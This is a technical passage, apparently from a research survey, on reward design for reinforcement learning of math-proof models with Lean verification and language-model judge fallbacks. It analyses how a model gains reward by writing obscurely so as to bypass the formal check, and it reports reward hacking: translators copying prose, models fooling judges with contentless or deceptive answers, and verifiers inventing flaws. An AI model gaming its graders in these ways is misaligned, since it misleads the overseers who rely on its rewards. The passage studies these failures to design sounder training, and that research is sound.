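When a failed translation carries no penalty, a wrong attempt scores better if it can't be translated. In the group of eight, a wrong attempt gets −1.22 if the pipeline can check it and 0 if the pipeline can't translate it.

To see when obscurity pays, suppose that the pipeline always judges clear writing correctly and never manages to translate obscure writing. Let $q$ be the chance that an attempt is correct, $b$ the mean reward that GRPO subtracts, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation it divides by. A clear attempt then has an expected advantage of

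$$\frac{q(1-b) - (1-q)b}{\sigma} = \frac{q-b}{\sigma},$$

and an obscure one has 0. Training therefore favors clear writing when $q$ is above $b$ and obscure writing when $q$ is below it. With a zero fallback, the obscure attempt gets $-b/\sigma$, which is exactly what a clear wrong attempt gets. Clear writing then wins whenever there is any chance of being right.

The model can learn this without a deliberate plan, as long as some feature of its writing, such as skipping the step it can't justify, is more common when its solution is likely to be wrong.

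The two invented styles show the same effect with an imperfect pipeline. The table assumes a large group with equal numbers of each.

| Average advantage | Explicit, correct | Explicit, wrong | Compressed, correct | Compressed, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero fallback | +1.09 | −0.61 | −0.22 | −0.61 |
| Dropped before the mean | +0.64 | −0.87 | +0.12 | −0.19 |
| Masked after the mean | +1.19 | −0.48 | +0.27 | −0.09 |

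Dropping attempts that fail to translate fixes the unfairness between styles. Among attempts with a verdict, explicit writing averages 0.59 and compressed writing 0.49, close to the 0.60 and 0.50 that an answer key would give. Training now makes a correct compressed attempt more likely. But a wrong attempt does far better compressed than explicit, unlike with a zero fallback. The break-even point is again the mean, so an attempt with less than a 57% chance of being correct does better in compressed form. With masking, the break-even point is only 30%, because failed translations still count as zeros in the mean.

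This difference matters more as training goes on. Suppose the model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across its attempts, and that all of them start out clear. The mean is 50%, so attempts below 50% become obscure. With dropping, the mean of the remaining attempts is then 75%, so those below 75% become obscure too, and this continues until almost nothing is translatable. With masking, each attempt that becomes obscure lowers the mean, and the process settles with about 41% of attempts obscure.

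### What truncated answers show

The closest tested parallel is the treatment of answers that run past the length limit. By default, *DAPO* punished truncated answers, which can penalize sound reasoning just for being long. Masking these answers instead raised a Qwen2.5-32B model's score on the AIME 2024 competition from 30 to 36. In a later stage, adding a length penalty that grows over the last 4,096 tokens before the limit raised the score from 38 to 41, so the final recipe still penalizes length.

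In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on 200 coding problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. They used PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO descends. PPO uses a second network, called the critic, to predict the average reward, where GRPO uses the group mean. When they removed truncated answers from both the update and the critic's training, which corresponds to leaving failed attempts out, the average reward of completed answers rose, but the share of truncated answers approached 100% and overall reward stayed low.

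Their analysis explains why. Let $C$ be the event that an attempt is complete, or here that it gets a verdict. Let $m_C$ be the average reward of such attempts and $m$ the average over all attempts, with failures counted as 0. With $G$ again the change in weights that makes an attempt more likely, the update when $m$ is the baseline is

$$\mathbb{E}[(R-m)G \mid C] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid C] + (m_C - m)\,\nabla \log P(C).$$

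The first term improves the reward among attempts with a verdict, and the second makes verdicts more common. Dropping uses $m_C$ as the baseline, so the second term vanishes and nothing in the update discourages failed translations. In the group of eight, $m_C = 0.6$ and $m = 0.375$, so masking still favours translatable writing, with a strength of $m_C - m = 0.225$. The identity holds for whole attempts and does not account for the limits that PPO and GRPO place on each update.

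Masking alone, with the critic still trained on every answer, gave the highest reward of the three filtering choices that Zhou and colleagues compared. But two of three runs on the coding task collapsed until the researchers also changed how the critic learned. *VL Norm* (2025) reports a milder version of the problem on a number puzzle, where masking truncated answers produced the longest responses of the methods it compared.

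Truncation resembles failed translation in the most important respect, because in both cases the model's own writing affects whether it gets a verdict. But a truncated answer has usually not reached a conclusion, so masking it discards little that deserves a reward, whereas an untranslatable solution may be complete and correct. Length is also easy to measure, so a graded penalty can start before the limit, while there is no similarly easy way to measure how close a proof is to being untranslatable. A pipeline can also retry the translation of the same solution, but it cannot grade an ending that the model never wrote.

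### Which problems survive

Dropping failed attempts, like a zero fallback, gives the model less practice on topics that are hard to formalize. The remaining attempts are a fair sample only if failure is unrelated to the topic, the difficulty and the correctness of the solution. In *MathForm*'s benchmark results, failure varies widely with topic and difficulty. With eight tries per problem, its translator produced a statement that passed the check of meaning for 95% of the competition problems in FormalMATH-Lite, 47% of the combinatorics problems in CombiBench and 37% of the advanced algebra problems in FATE-X. If a training set had equal numbers of problems from each benchmark, dropping the failures would leave it 53% FormalMATH-Lite, 26% CombiBench and 21% FATE-X.

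A second bias acts within each problem. If wrong solutions fail to translate more often than right ones, the remaining attempts overstate the model's accuracy. GRPO then compares each new attempt with a mean that is too high, so a correct attempt gets too little credit. If the longer, more careful solutions fail more often, the bias is reversed. Resampling to fill the batch corrects neither bias, because the replacements pass through the same filter.

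Weighting the surviving problems by topic could restore the original mix of topics, but it cannot represent problems that never translate. The *MathForm* pipeline used some of those problems to train the translator with reinforcement learning. It selected, from the statements that had failed every round of repair, 3,000 that were hard but within reach.

### Trying the translation again

Translating again addresses the failure directly and leaves the model's solution unchanged. *CriticLean* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) does this in a loop. A 7-billion-parameter translator keeps trying until a statement both compiles and passes a critic, a language model trained specifically for the meaning check, or until the tries run out.

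On 50 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, human reviewers found 38% of translations correct after a single pass, 54% when the loop retried until the statement compiled, and 84% when it also retried until the critic approved. Adding the critic therefore raised accuracy more than adding the compiler check did. The 84% may describe only accepted translations rather than all problems, since the Omni-MATH entries in the finished dataset are also 84% accurate.

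A second test, on 500 problems, counted how many ever got an accepted translation.

| Tries allowed | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems with an accepted translation | 12.6% | 27.4% | 34.0% | 45.8% | 49.0% | 52.8% |

The first nine retries added 21.4 percentage points and the last hundred added 3.8. The 47.2% of problems that never passed used 200 tries each, which alone averages about 94 tries per problem across the whole sample. That is probably too many for a training run that has to wait for its rewards, and almost half of the problems would still need a fallback.

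Newer systems get more from fewer rounds by giving the translator a description of its errors. The first round supplied about 69% of the data that *MathForm*'s pipeline accepted, the second 20% and the third 11%. *FormalRx* (2026) compared a detailed diagnosis with a bare accept-or-reject signal on 100 problems. Three rounds of repair raised the share of problems with a faithful translation among eight candidates from 42% to 44% with the bare signal and to 49% with the diagnosis, though the third round of diagnosis added nothing.

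*Sage* (Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues, 2026) combines Lean's error messages with a critique of meaning and a suggested repair. On Omni-MATH, with up to five rounds of this feedback and four runs per problem, 73.3% of problems got a statement that compiled and that an independent judge model found faithful. Goedel-Formalizer-V2, a translator from the family that JURY-RL uses, reached 42.0%. On 175 olympiad problems that nobody had formalized before, the figures were 87.4% for *Sage* and 19.4% for Goedel-Formalizer-V2.

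Repair can work well when the result can be checked against something more reliable than a judge. In *AuXSpec*, each program specification had to give the right result on fixed test cases, and written proofs have no equivalent. Only 34.8% of the problems passed every stage at the first attempt, but 97.7% did with up to 18 rounds of repair, most of them within two. Expert review of 300 problems still found errors in 21.

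### More tries, more chances for a wrong translation

Retries raise coverage, but each one gives an unfaithful translation another chance to pass the check. On 500 hand-labeled pairs of problems and Lean statements, Peng and colleagues found that their best critic accepted 14.4% of the wrong translations. QwQ-32B, which checks meaning in JURY-RL, accepted 20.8% of the wrong translations and 93.6% of the right ones.

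In this invented example, half the questions are easy to translate and half are beyond the translator. On an easy question, 60% of attempts are faithful and 20% compile with the wrong meaning. On a hard one, no attempts are faithful and 50% compile with the wrong meaning. The results below assume QwQ-32B's error rates and independent attempts.

| Tries allowed | Coverage | Accepted translations that are unfaithful |
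|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 21% |
| 10 | 83% | 44% |

For any single question, the share of accepted translations that are faithful stays the same however many tries the loop makes. The overall share falls because late acceptances come mostly from questions that the translator cannot express. The true effect is probably smaller, because real tries are not independent and a checker that rejects a mistake once will often reject it again.

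Repairing a translation only to make it compile adds a further bias because, as Hirtz and colleagues warn, dropping or trivializing a hypothesis is an easy way to remove a type error. In the *FormalRx* test, one round of diagnosis raised the share of candidates that compiled from 51.4% to 95.7%, but the share of problems with a faithful translation rose by only four percentage points. Strong models have not closed this gap between compiling and being faithful. Three experts read 200 geometry statements that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for *MechGeo* (2026) and initially judged 157 of them faithful.

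A translator trained to pass the checks is even more likely to exploit their weaknesses. *FormaRL* (2025) rewards a translator for passing both a compile check and a check of meaning, and reports severe reward hacking when either is missing. Without the compile check, the translator learned to copy the original problem's prose, which preserves the meaning without formalizing anything.

The loop's stopping rule matters as much as its limit on tries. If the loop retries until it finds a translation that Lean can prove, a wrong solution gets another chance to be verified with each try. At the 2% false acceptance rate in the style example, ten independent tries would verify 18% of wrong solutions. Stopping at the first verdict of either kind would verify far fewer. Retrying the untranslatable attempts until each had a verdict would verify 94% of correct explicit attempts and 2.5% of wrong ones,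 compared with 80% and 10% for compressed attempts. The average rewards would be 0.57 for explicit attempts and 0.45 for compressed ones, far closer to the answer key's averages than the 0.49 and 0.11 under a zero fallback. These figures assume that every solution eventually translates, but a solution that relies on a theorem missing from Mathlib will not.

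## Falling back to a language-model judge

A language-model judge can read a solution that the pipeline failed to translate. An attempt earns 1 if Lean verifies it and 0 if it fails Lean's check. Every other attempt goes to the judge, whose score becomes the reward without the cap that blended rewards use, so an attempt the judge approves earns as much as one that Lean verified.

A language-model judge can give correct work credit without a translation. In the group of eight, the judge reads the three correct attempts that the pipeline could not translate. If it accepts 95% of correct attempts, it accepts all three with 86% probability, and the advantages then match those from an answer key. If it misses one, the five rewarded attempts get +0.77 and the other three, including the correct one it missed, get −1.29. This example makes the rule look better than it is, however, because both wrong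 attempts have already failed the formal check and the judge never sees them.

The risk is clearer when the question itself cannot be formalized and all eight attempts go to the judge. Suppose all eight are wrong and the judge accepts 30% of wrong attempts, independently of one another. In 94% of such groups, it accepts some attempts but not all, which produces an update in favor of wrong attempts. Giving all eight zero reward would produce no update. If the judge accepted only 5% of wrong attempts, this would still happen in 34% of groups, and an attempt that was the only one accepted would get an advantage of +2.65. Random mistakes would largely cancel out over many groups, but mistakes that follow a pattern, such as favoring confident wording, add up and teach the model that pattern.

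### A choice between two graders

The model cannot choose its grader directly, but its writing affects whether translation succeeds, and so which grader it meets. The two invented styles show what follows. Let the judge accept a share $t$ of the correct attempts that reach it and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. The average reward of a style $s$ is

$$R_s = V_s + t\,C_s + f\,W_s ,$$

where $V_s$ is the share of its attempts that the pipeline verifies, $C_s$ the share that are correct but untranslatable, and $W_s$ the share that are wrong and untranslatable.

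| | Explicit | Compressed |
|---|---|---|
| Verified ($V$) | 0.488 | 0.110 |
| Correct but untranslatable ($C$) | 0.090 | 0.375 |
| Wrong and untranslatable ($W$) | 0.080 | 0.400 |
| Average reward with $t = 95\%$, $f = 30\%$ | 0.598 | 0.586 |

Explicit writing is correct more often, but the two rewards are now almost equal. If the judge accepts slightly more wrong attempts, the order reverses. Setting the two rewards equal and solving for $f$ gives the threshold

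$$f^* = \frac{(V_e - V_c) - t\,(C_c - C_e)}{W_c - W_e},$$

where $e$ stands for explicit and $c$ for compressed. The formula applies when the compressed style sends more wrong attempts to the judge, as it does here. With these numbers, $f^* = (0.378 - 0.95 \times 0.285)/0.32 = 33.5\%$. Above that rate, the less accurate style pays better.

A judge that accepts more of the correct attempts has a lower threshold, because nearly all of the extra credit goes to compressed writing. The threshold is 47% at $t = 80\%$ and 29% at $t = 100\%$. The numerator can be negative, in which case compressed writing earns more reward even under a judge that never accepts a wrong attempt, because the formal check denies reward to too many correct explicit attempts.

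The reversal comes from pairing a strict grader, which accepts 2% of wrong attempts, with a lenient judge that the model can reach by changing its style. If the same judge scored every attempt, explicit writing would earn $0.6t + 0.4f$ and compressed writing $0.5t + 0.5f$. The difference is $0.1(t-f)$, so explicit writing would earn more under any judge that accepts correct attempts more often than wrong ones.

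The advantages show both the benefit and the cost. The table again assumes a large group with equal numbers of each style.

| Average advantage | Explicit, correct | Explicit, wrong | Compressed, correct | Compressed, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +0.90 | −1.11 | +0.90 | −1.11 |
| Zero fallback | +1.09 | −0.61 | −0.22 | −0.61 |
| Judge fallback | +0.71 | −1.04 | +0.65 | −0.68 |

With a language-model judge as the fallback, correct compressed attempts earn nearly as much reward as correct explicit ones. Giving untranslatable attempts zero reward or dropping them does not achieve this. But a wrong attempt loses much less reward if the model compresses it than if it writes the steps explicitly.

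An attempt's chance of being correct, $q$, determines which way the model should write it. Take again a pipeline that always judges clear writing correctly and never manages to translate obscure writing. Clear writing earns $q$ on average, and obscure writing earns $tq + f(1-q)$, so obscurity pays when

$$q < \frac{f}{f + (1-t)} .$$

With $t = 95\%$ and $f = 30\%$, writing obscurely raises the expected reward for any attempt with less than an 86% chance of being correct. The imperfect pipeline in the style example has the same break-even point. Lowering $f$ to 5% lowers the break-even point to 50%. If the judge accepts every correct attempt and a few wrong ones, the break-even point is 100%, so obscure writing never has a lower expected reward than clear writing.

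These effects can reinforce one another during training. If the model writes only in the explicit style, 17% of its attempts reach the judge, compared with 77.5% if it writes only in the compressed style. As compressed writing spreads, the judge assigns more of the reward, so training has more opportunity to find and amplify whatever the judge wrongly accepts. This raises $f$ and further increases the reward for compressed writing. If $f$ reached 60%, compressed writing would earn 0.71 and explicit writing 0.62. As the model switched to compressed writing, its average reward would rise while its share of correct solutions fell from 60% to 50%.

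### What average accuracy hides

The $f$ in the threshold is the judge's error rate on untranslatable attempts, which can be very different from its rate on a general test set. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of wrong explicit attempts and 45% of wrong compressed ones, since skipped steps hide errors. With equal numbers of attempts in each style, it accepts 29% of all wrong attempts, which is below the threshold of 33.5%. But most wrong attempts that fail to translate are compressed, so the judge accepts 39% of the wrong attempts that reach it. Compressed writing then earns more than explicit writing (0.646 versus 0.582).

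The proportion of correct attempts also changes. Chen and colleagues compared a judge with their Lean pipeline on the JURY-RL training set. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts.

| Grader | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 75.9% | 96.1% |
| Lean pipeline | 84.5% | 88.0% |

The judge misses fewer correct answers than the Lean pipeline but, by these figures, accepts about 1.9 times as many wrong ones. If half of the answers were correct, as at the start of the training run with Qwen2.5-7B, the judge would accept roughly 32% of wrong answers and the Lean pipeline roughly 17%. Both rates would be higher if more of the answers were correct. The Lean pipeline's false acceptances come mostly from unfaithful translations.

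A fallback would use that judge only on groups where the Lean pipeline was inconclusive. By the earlier estimate, the most common answer was correct in about 13% of these groups at the start and 28% at checkpoint 400. If the judge kept the same error rates on them, only about 31% of the answers it accepted would be correct at the start and 54% at checkpoint 400. Both figures are lower than its 75.9% precision because that precision applies to a population with far more correct answers.

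The judge also rejected a correct answer, 1152, on the problem of maximizing $xy(72-3x-4y)$. It replaced the expression with a non-equivalent function of the single variable $t = x+y$ and arrived at $x = y = 18/7$, where the original expression is only about 357.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured judges on leftovers of this kind, in their case responses that a rule-based checker had not accepted when it compared the final answer with an answer key. On DeepscaleR, a set of competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter judge had 70% precision and 50% recall on these responses. The rules and the judge together kept precision above 98%, because the rules had already accepted most of the correct responses and almost never accepted a wrong one.

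This judge's precision was low because most of the leftovers were wrong. Random guessing had a precision of 7% on them, so only about 7% were correct. The judge must therefore have accepted only about 2% of the wrong ones, but there were so many wrong ones that they made up 30% of its acceptances.

These judges also had an easier task than a fallback judge for failed translations would have, because they received the reference answer and only had to decide whether the response matched it. A judge grading a written proof without an answer key has to find the errors itself.

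### Judges as the source of reward

Chen and colleagues also trained models on a judge's verdicts alone, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. These runs averaged 35.5% over nine benchmarks and three models, compared with 37.1% for JURY-RL and 35.8% for the Lean pipeline with a zero fallback. Training on the judge's verdicts scored higher than the zero fallback on the two smaller models and lower on Qwen2.5-7B.

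Training on the judge also narrowed the range of problems that the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, could solve. On five mathematics benchmarks, its single-try accuracy rose from 29.7% to 44.1%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in several tries fell from 56.8% to 54.0%. Training on the true answers instead raised that share to 62.5%.

None of these runs used a judge as the fallback. JURY-RL's ablation compares four fallback rewards, none of them a judge, so it cannot show whether a judge would work better than a reward of zero in a Lean pipeline. The nearest test is a training experiment by Huang and colleagues, which has the same structure but uses a rule-based checker as the primary check. Their baseline gives 0 to every response the checker rejects, while their hybrid sends those responses to a judge and rewards the ones it approves.

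When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on DeepscaleR with GRPO, the best checkpoint averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks with the hybrid of rules and judge, and 55.0% with rules alone. The gap did not close with further training, and the judge added 25.7% to the training time. On a general science dataset where the rules recognized only 47% of correct responses, the hybrid's gain over rules alone was 3.6 points. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) similarly reports, from training runs with both kinds of checker, that a strong model-based checker matters more when the answers are harder to verify.

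The judge in that hybrid was a general reasoning model, which Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned for verification. On the leftovers from their four datasets, fine-tuning raised its average precision from 68% to 73% and its average recall from 49% to 62%. But it did worse as a source of reward. After about 450 training iterations, the reward it gave rose sharply, while the reward GPT-4o assigned to a sample of 1,000 training questions diverged from it and later fell steeply. The best checkpoint scored 55.6%, barely above rules alone, and the run eventually collapsed. On Skywork-OR1, another set of mathematics problems, replacing the general judge with the fine-tuned one lowered accuracy from 58.7% to 55.5%.

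The model had learned to get this judge to accept answers with no mathematical content. In a Lean pipeline that translates each attempt, an empty or meaningless answer cannot be translated, so a judge fallback would send it to the grader most likely to accept it, bypassing the formal check. A simple test that gives 0 reward to any attempt without a readable argument would catch the crudest of these answers, but not those that look like mathematics.

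To see how widespread the weakness was, Huang and colleagues built 13 types of deceptive answer for each of 471 problems and tested a range of judges on them. Larger judges tended to be harder to fool, but judges of the same size could differ widely. Across all types, the deceptive answers fooled Qwen2.5-72B 1.2% of the time and the mathematics-specialized model of the same size 12.0% of the time. Several types fooled the general 1.5-billion-parameter judge more than 20% of the time, even though the model being trained had never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model was not strong enough to find the weakness. If so, a judge that is not exploited in one training run may still be exploited in the next, when a stronger model is being trained.

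A judge that gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning was much harder to fool. The deceptive answers in the main results fooled one such judge, xVerify-3B, at most 1.1% of the time. In a full training run, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, with no late collapse. Huang and colleagues argue that a deceptive answer can steer a judge's written reasoning. It is doubtful that this remedy transfers to proofs, because comparing an answer with a key takes little reasoning, but finding a gap in a long argument probably takes a great deal.

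### Training a judge to read proofs

The judge that failed in that experiment had 1.5 billion parameters, and a much stronger judge might not fail in the same way. The best evidence for this is in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, where Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write proofs with a judge as the source of its reward and no formal check.

Their judge, which they call a verifier, reads a problem and a proof, lists the flaws it finds, and scores the proof. It gives 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs of contest problems, and the researchers used these scores to train the verifier by reinforcement learning. The reward was $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s'$ is the verifier's score and $s$ is the mathematician's.

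Under that reward, the verifier can give a flawed proof the right score, invent the flaws it reports, and still earn full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier, which reads the verifier's report and checks whether the flaws exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. Report quality, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the verifier's scores.

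The proof-writing model has to produce a proof and an assessment of it. If the output has the right format, the reward is

$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z ,$$

where $R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof. $R_Z$ measures the self-assessment: it is one minus the gap between the model's score for its own proof and the verifier's, multiplied by the meta-verifier's score for the assessment. A proof that scores 0 earns 0.24 if the model admits the flaws accurately and 0 if it claims the proof is perfect. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. This makes bluffing costly, but only bluffing that the verifier detects. If the verifier misses a flaw, a false claim of correctness earns full reward and admitting the flaw earns less.

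Shao and colleagues reduce this risk by retraining the verifier as the proof writer improves. They generate several verification reports for each new proof and have the meta-verifier check any that identify a flaw. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the reports with the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms no flaws in any report, the proof gets a label of 1. They send the remaining cases to human experts or discard them. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labeling entirely, and spot checks showed that its labels agreed well with expert judgments. A flawed proof still enters the training data as correct if every report misses the flaw.

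Mathematicians judged that the model had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and they gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. A model that had learned only to get high marks from its judge could not have done this well. But the graded proofs came from a compute-intensive search, which began with 64 proofs per problem, checked each one 64 times and repeatedly revised the best. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds.

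Reading every attempt 64 times is impractical for a training fallback, but even two readings could help. In the style example, suppose the judge's errors are independent across readings, and an untranslatable attempt earns reward only if the judge accepts it both times. The judge then accepts 90% of correct attempts and 9% of wrong ones. Explicit writing earns 0.576 and compressed writing 0.484, a gap of 0.092, which is close to the 0.10 gap that an answer key gives. But repeated readings by one model share many errors, and if the errors repeated exactly, the second reading would change nothing.

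*DeepSeekMath-V2* does not settle how well a judge performs on mathematics that cannot be formalized. Its tests include combinatorics, where translation often fails, but Shao and colleagues did not choose problems for that reason. Contest problems also use a limited range of standard concepts, so the results do not show how well a judge handles arguments that rely on theory missing from Mathlib.

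### Labels from other judges

Because expert labels are expensive, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) get most of the labels in *Proof-RM* from language models. Three models read each proof a total of five times, and the proof enters the data only if all five verdicts agree. The researchers then group the proofs by source, prompting method and the model that wrote them. Human reviewers check samples from each group in three rounds, and the group stays only if the models' labels match theirs at least 75% of the time in the first round, 80% in the second and 90% in the third. This produced 20,904 labeled proofs from 28 groups.

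The unanimity rule makes the labels cleaner by removing the hard cases. Proofs on which the five readings disagree are probably the ones a fallback judge most needs to train on, and the training set contains none. Yang and colleagues kept such proofs in their test set, where human experts labeled every proof individually, so testing can reveal a weakness that the training data cannot correct.

Their judge had a loophole similar to the one in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Training rewarded it for reaching a correct true-or-false verdict after a long stretch of reasoning, and incoherent reasoning sometimes reached the right verdict and earned the reward. Accuracy then fell sharply and the output became repetitive. Using another language model to supervise the fluency of the reasoning and changing how training weighted long and short outputs kept the process stable for more than 312 steps.

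Yang and colleagues evaluated the finished judge on accuracy, generalization and the ability to pick good proofs from several candidates. These tests do not show what happens when a model trains against the judge for hundreds of steps, as in the training where Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge failed. The problems came from olympiads, the Putnam competition and Chinese college entrance exams, and here too nobody chose them because they were impossible to formalize.

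### Labels from Lean

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to label training data for a judge that reads proofs without Lean code. Claude models wrote a proof for each of about 17,800 theorem statements from public collections of formal mathematics. They paired every sentence with a Lean step and received no feedback from Lean while writing. Lean then checked the steps in order. Steps before the first failure were labeled "correct", and the failing step and all later ones were labeled "incorrect". The judge trained only on the sentences and their labels.

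A Lean step can fail even when the mathematics is sound, so another model call classified each failure. In an audit, Claude Opus 5 checked proofs without seeing their labels and found no error in 20 of the 47 that had been labeled incorrect before the final filtering. Some failure classes concern the formalization, such as applying a rewriting rule in the wrong direction, and the auditor judged 77% to 93% of the flagged steps in these classes sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed all proofs in these classes, which were 35.8% of those labeled incorrect. In each of the two largest remaining classes, the auditor still judged 13 of 30 flagged steps sound. A judge trained on these labels may therefore learn to reject some correct steps that are merely hard to write in Lean, and a fallback would send it many such steps.

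The final set has 10,634 proofs. With the same training method and number of updates, a 4-billion-parameter judge trained on it outperformed one trained on PRM800K, a large set of human step labels, on four of five benchmarks. The benchmark most relevant to a fallback is IMO-GradingBench, which has about 33 human-graded proofs for each of 30 olympiad-level problems. It uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. The last column below shows, for each result, the share of flawed proofs the judge would accept if it accepted 95% of correct ones at the same balanced accuracy.

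| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Implied acceptance of flawed proofs |
|---|---|---|
| PRM800K-trained, 4B | 57.0% | 81% |
| LeanPRM-trained, 4B | 66.4% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.7% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.2% | 29% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.4% | 24% |

Under the 33.5% threshold from the style example, compressed writing would earn more reward than explicit writing with either small judge, almost exactly the same with Claude Sonnet 5, and less with the two strongest models. This comparison gives only a rough sense of scale, because the threshold comes from invented numbers and olympiad proofs are hard to grade. The benchmark also tests judges on proofs that nobody optimized against them.

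The small judges' weakness matters even without such pressure. The PRM800K-trained judge accepted about 79% of all the proofs, although only 30% were correct. When choosing one proof from 16, the LeanPRM-trained judge picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the PRM800K-trained judge and 32.4% for random choice.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues leave using their judge as a training reward to future work. Their external benchmarks contain ordinary written proofs with no Lean steps attached, so the gains there show that what the judge learned from Lean carries over to informal writing. It is harder to know whether it also carries over to mathematics that Lean cannot yet express, because the method filters that mathematics out. Every training theorem began with a formal statement, and 98% of the final proofs come from two formal collections. If a proof relies on a result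 that Mathlib lacks, its Lean step will usually fail. The method then either discards the proof as a formalization failure or keeps it as an example of bad mathematics.

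## Blending formal and informal scores

When a judge's approval earns as much as a Lean proof, a model can gain by writing solutions that are never checked in Lean. A blended reward gives the judge's approval less weight than a formal verdict. Let $F$ be 1 for a verified attempt and 0 for any other, and let $J$ be the judge's score, from 0 to 1. Published designs combine $F$ and $J$ in three ways.

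A weighted sum adds them in fixed proportions:

$$R = \lambda F + (1-\lambda) J .$$

Fixed tiers assign a set reward to each outcome. In the simplest version, the judge's approval earns a cap $c$ that is below 1:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{verified} \\ c & \text{inconclusive, and the judge approves} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Bands use the formal verdict to choose a range and the judge's score to choose a position inside it:

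$$R = F + \alpha(2J-1) .$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, unverified attempts earn between −0.05 and 0.05, and verified ones between 0.95 and 1.05.

A weighted sum can also produce separate reward bands. With $\lambda = 0.7$, unverified attempts score between 0 and 0.3 and verified ones between 0.7 and 1. If $\lambda$ is below one half, the bands overlap, so an unverified attempt with a high judge score can receive more reward than a verified one with a low judge score.

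As written here, the sum and the bands also treat "inconclusive" and "checked and failed" the same, so an attempt that Lean refuted earns as much as an equally persuasive one that Lean never checked. Tiers avoid this by giving refuted attempts 0 regardless of the judge's score.

### What a cap does to the two writing styles

With a cap, the average reward of a style becomes

$$R_s = V_s + c\,(t\,C_s + f\,W_s),$$

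where $V_s$, $C_s$ and $W_s$ are again the shares of verified, correct but untranslatable, and wrong and untranslatable attempts. The table uses the same judge as before, which accepts 95% of correct attempts and 30% of wrong ones. The last column again assumes a pipeline that judges all clear writing correctly and translates no obscure writing, and gives the chance of being correct below which obscurity pays.

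| Cap | Explicit | Compressed | Obscurity pays below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero fallback) | 0.488 | 0.110 | never |
| 0.3 | 0.521 | 0.253 | 11% |
| 0.76 | 0.571 | 0.472 | 45% |
| 1 (full-value judge) | 0.598 | 0.586 | 86% |

At a cap of 0.3, explicit writing still scores much higher than compressed writing, and only attempts that are almost certainly wrong score better when written obscurely. With any cap below 0.62, compressed writing could not outscore explicit writing in this example even if the judge approved everything.

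The drawback is that correct compressed work gets little credit. In a large group with equal numbers of both styles, a correct compressed attempt gets an average advantage of +0.06, compared with −0.22 under a zero fallback and +0.65 under a full-value judge. A correct explicit attempt gets +1.09.

With a cap of 0.76, the gap between the styles is 0.10, the same as with the answer key, and the judge would have to accept 71% of wrong attempts before compressed writing earned more reward. But the right cap depends on how often each style fails to translate and how often the judge makes errors. A designer would have to estimate these rates, which change during training.

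Giving unverified work less reward makes most sense if such work often contains bad reasoning. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) translated the steps of model-written solutions into code and logical formulas. The formal check disproved 39.3% of the steps in solutions with a correct final answer and 52.4% in solutions with a wrong one. Some of those disproofs probably reflect bad translations, as the small difference between the two rates suggests, but a correct answer is still weak evidence that the argument behind it is sound.

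### Weighted sums

*LogicTrack* (2026) uses a weighted sum to guide a search for sound reasoning and does not train the model on it. Each step earns $\lambda$ times a fidelity score plus $(1-\lambda)$ times the verdict of a logic solver. If a step's translation has invalid syntax, the system retries up to a fixed number of times and then sets the verdict to 0, the same as for a step the solver refuted. Both kinds of step keep their fidelity score, so a refuted step with perfect fidelity can pass if the acceptance threshold is no higher than $\lambda$.

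*VeriLogic* handles missing verdicts more carefully. For each question, the model writes one argument that the claim is true, one that it is false, and one that the premises do not settle it. The reward for each argument $r$ is

$$R_r = \lambda_p R_{\text{path}} + \lambda_v R_{\text{ver}} + \lambda_c R_{\text{cons}} ,$$

where $R_{\text{path}}$ scores the argument's conclusion against the known answer, $R_{\text{ver}}$ is Lean's verdict on its proof, and $R_{\text{cons}}$ measures agreement with the proof and the final answer. The third argument has no proof, so its reward omits the Lean term. This does not put it at a disadvantage, because training compares it only with the "not settled" arguments in other attempts at the same question. The resulting advantage then affects only the text of that argument.

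A Lean pipeline for written mathematics could apply this principle by comparing untranslatable attempts only with one another. In the invented group of eight, the three untranslatable attempts would each get an advantage of 0 if the judge approved them all. However, a wrong untranslatable attempt would no longer be compared with verified ones, which would restore much of the incentive to write obscurely that comes with dropping attempts that can't be translated.

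*VeriLogic*'s ablations give only modest support for the weighted sum itself. With Qwen3-8B and formalized questions, average accuracy on six logic benchmarks was 90.00% before training, 92.70% after GRPO with a reward for the answer and format, and 93.67% with the separate rewards for each argument. The last gain is about 16 of the 1,700 test questions. A control run with random rewards reached 91.94%, so it achieved more than half of the total improvement.

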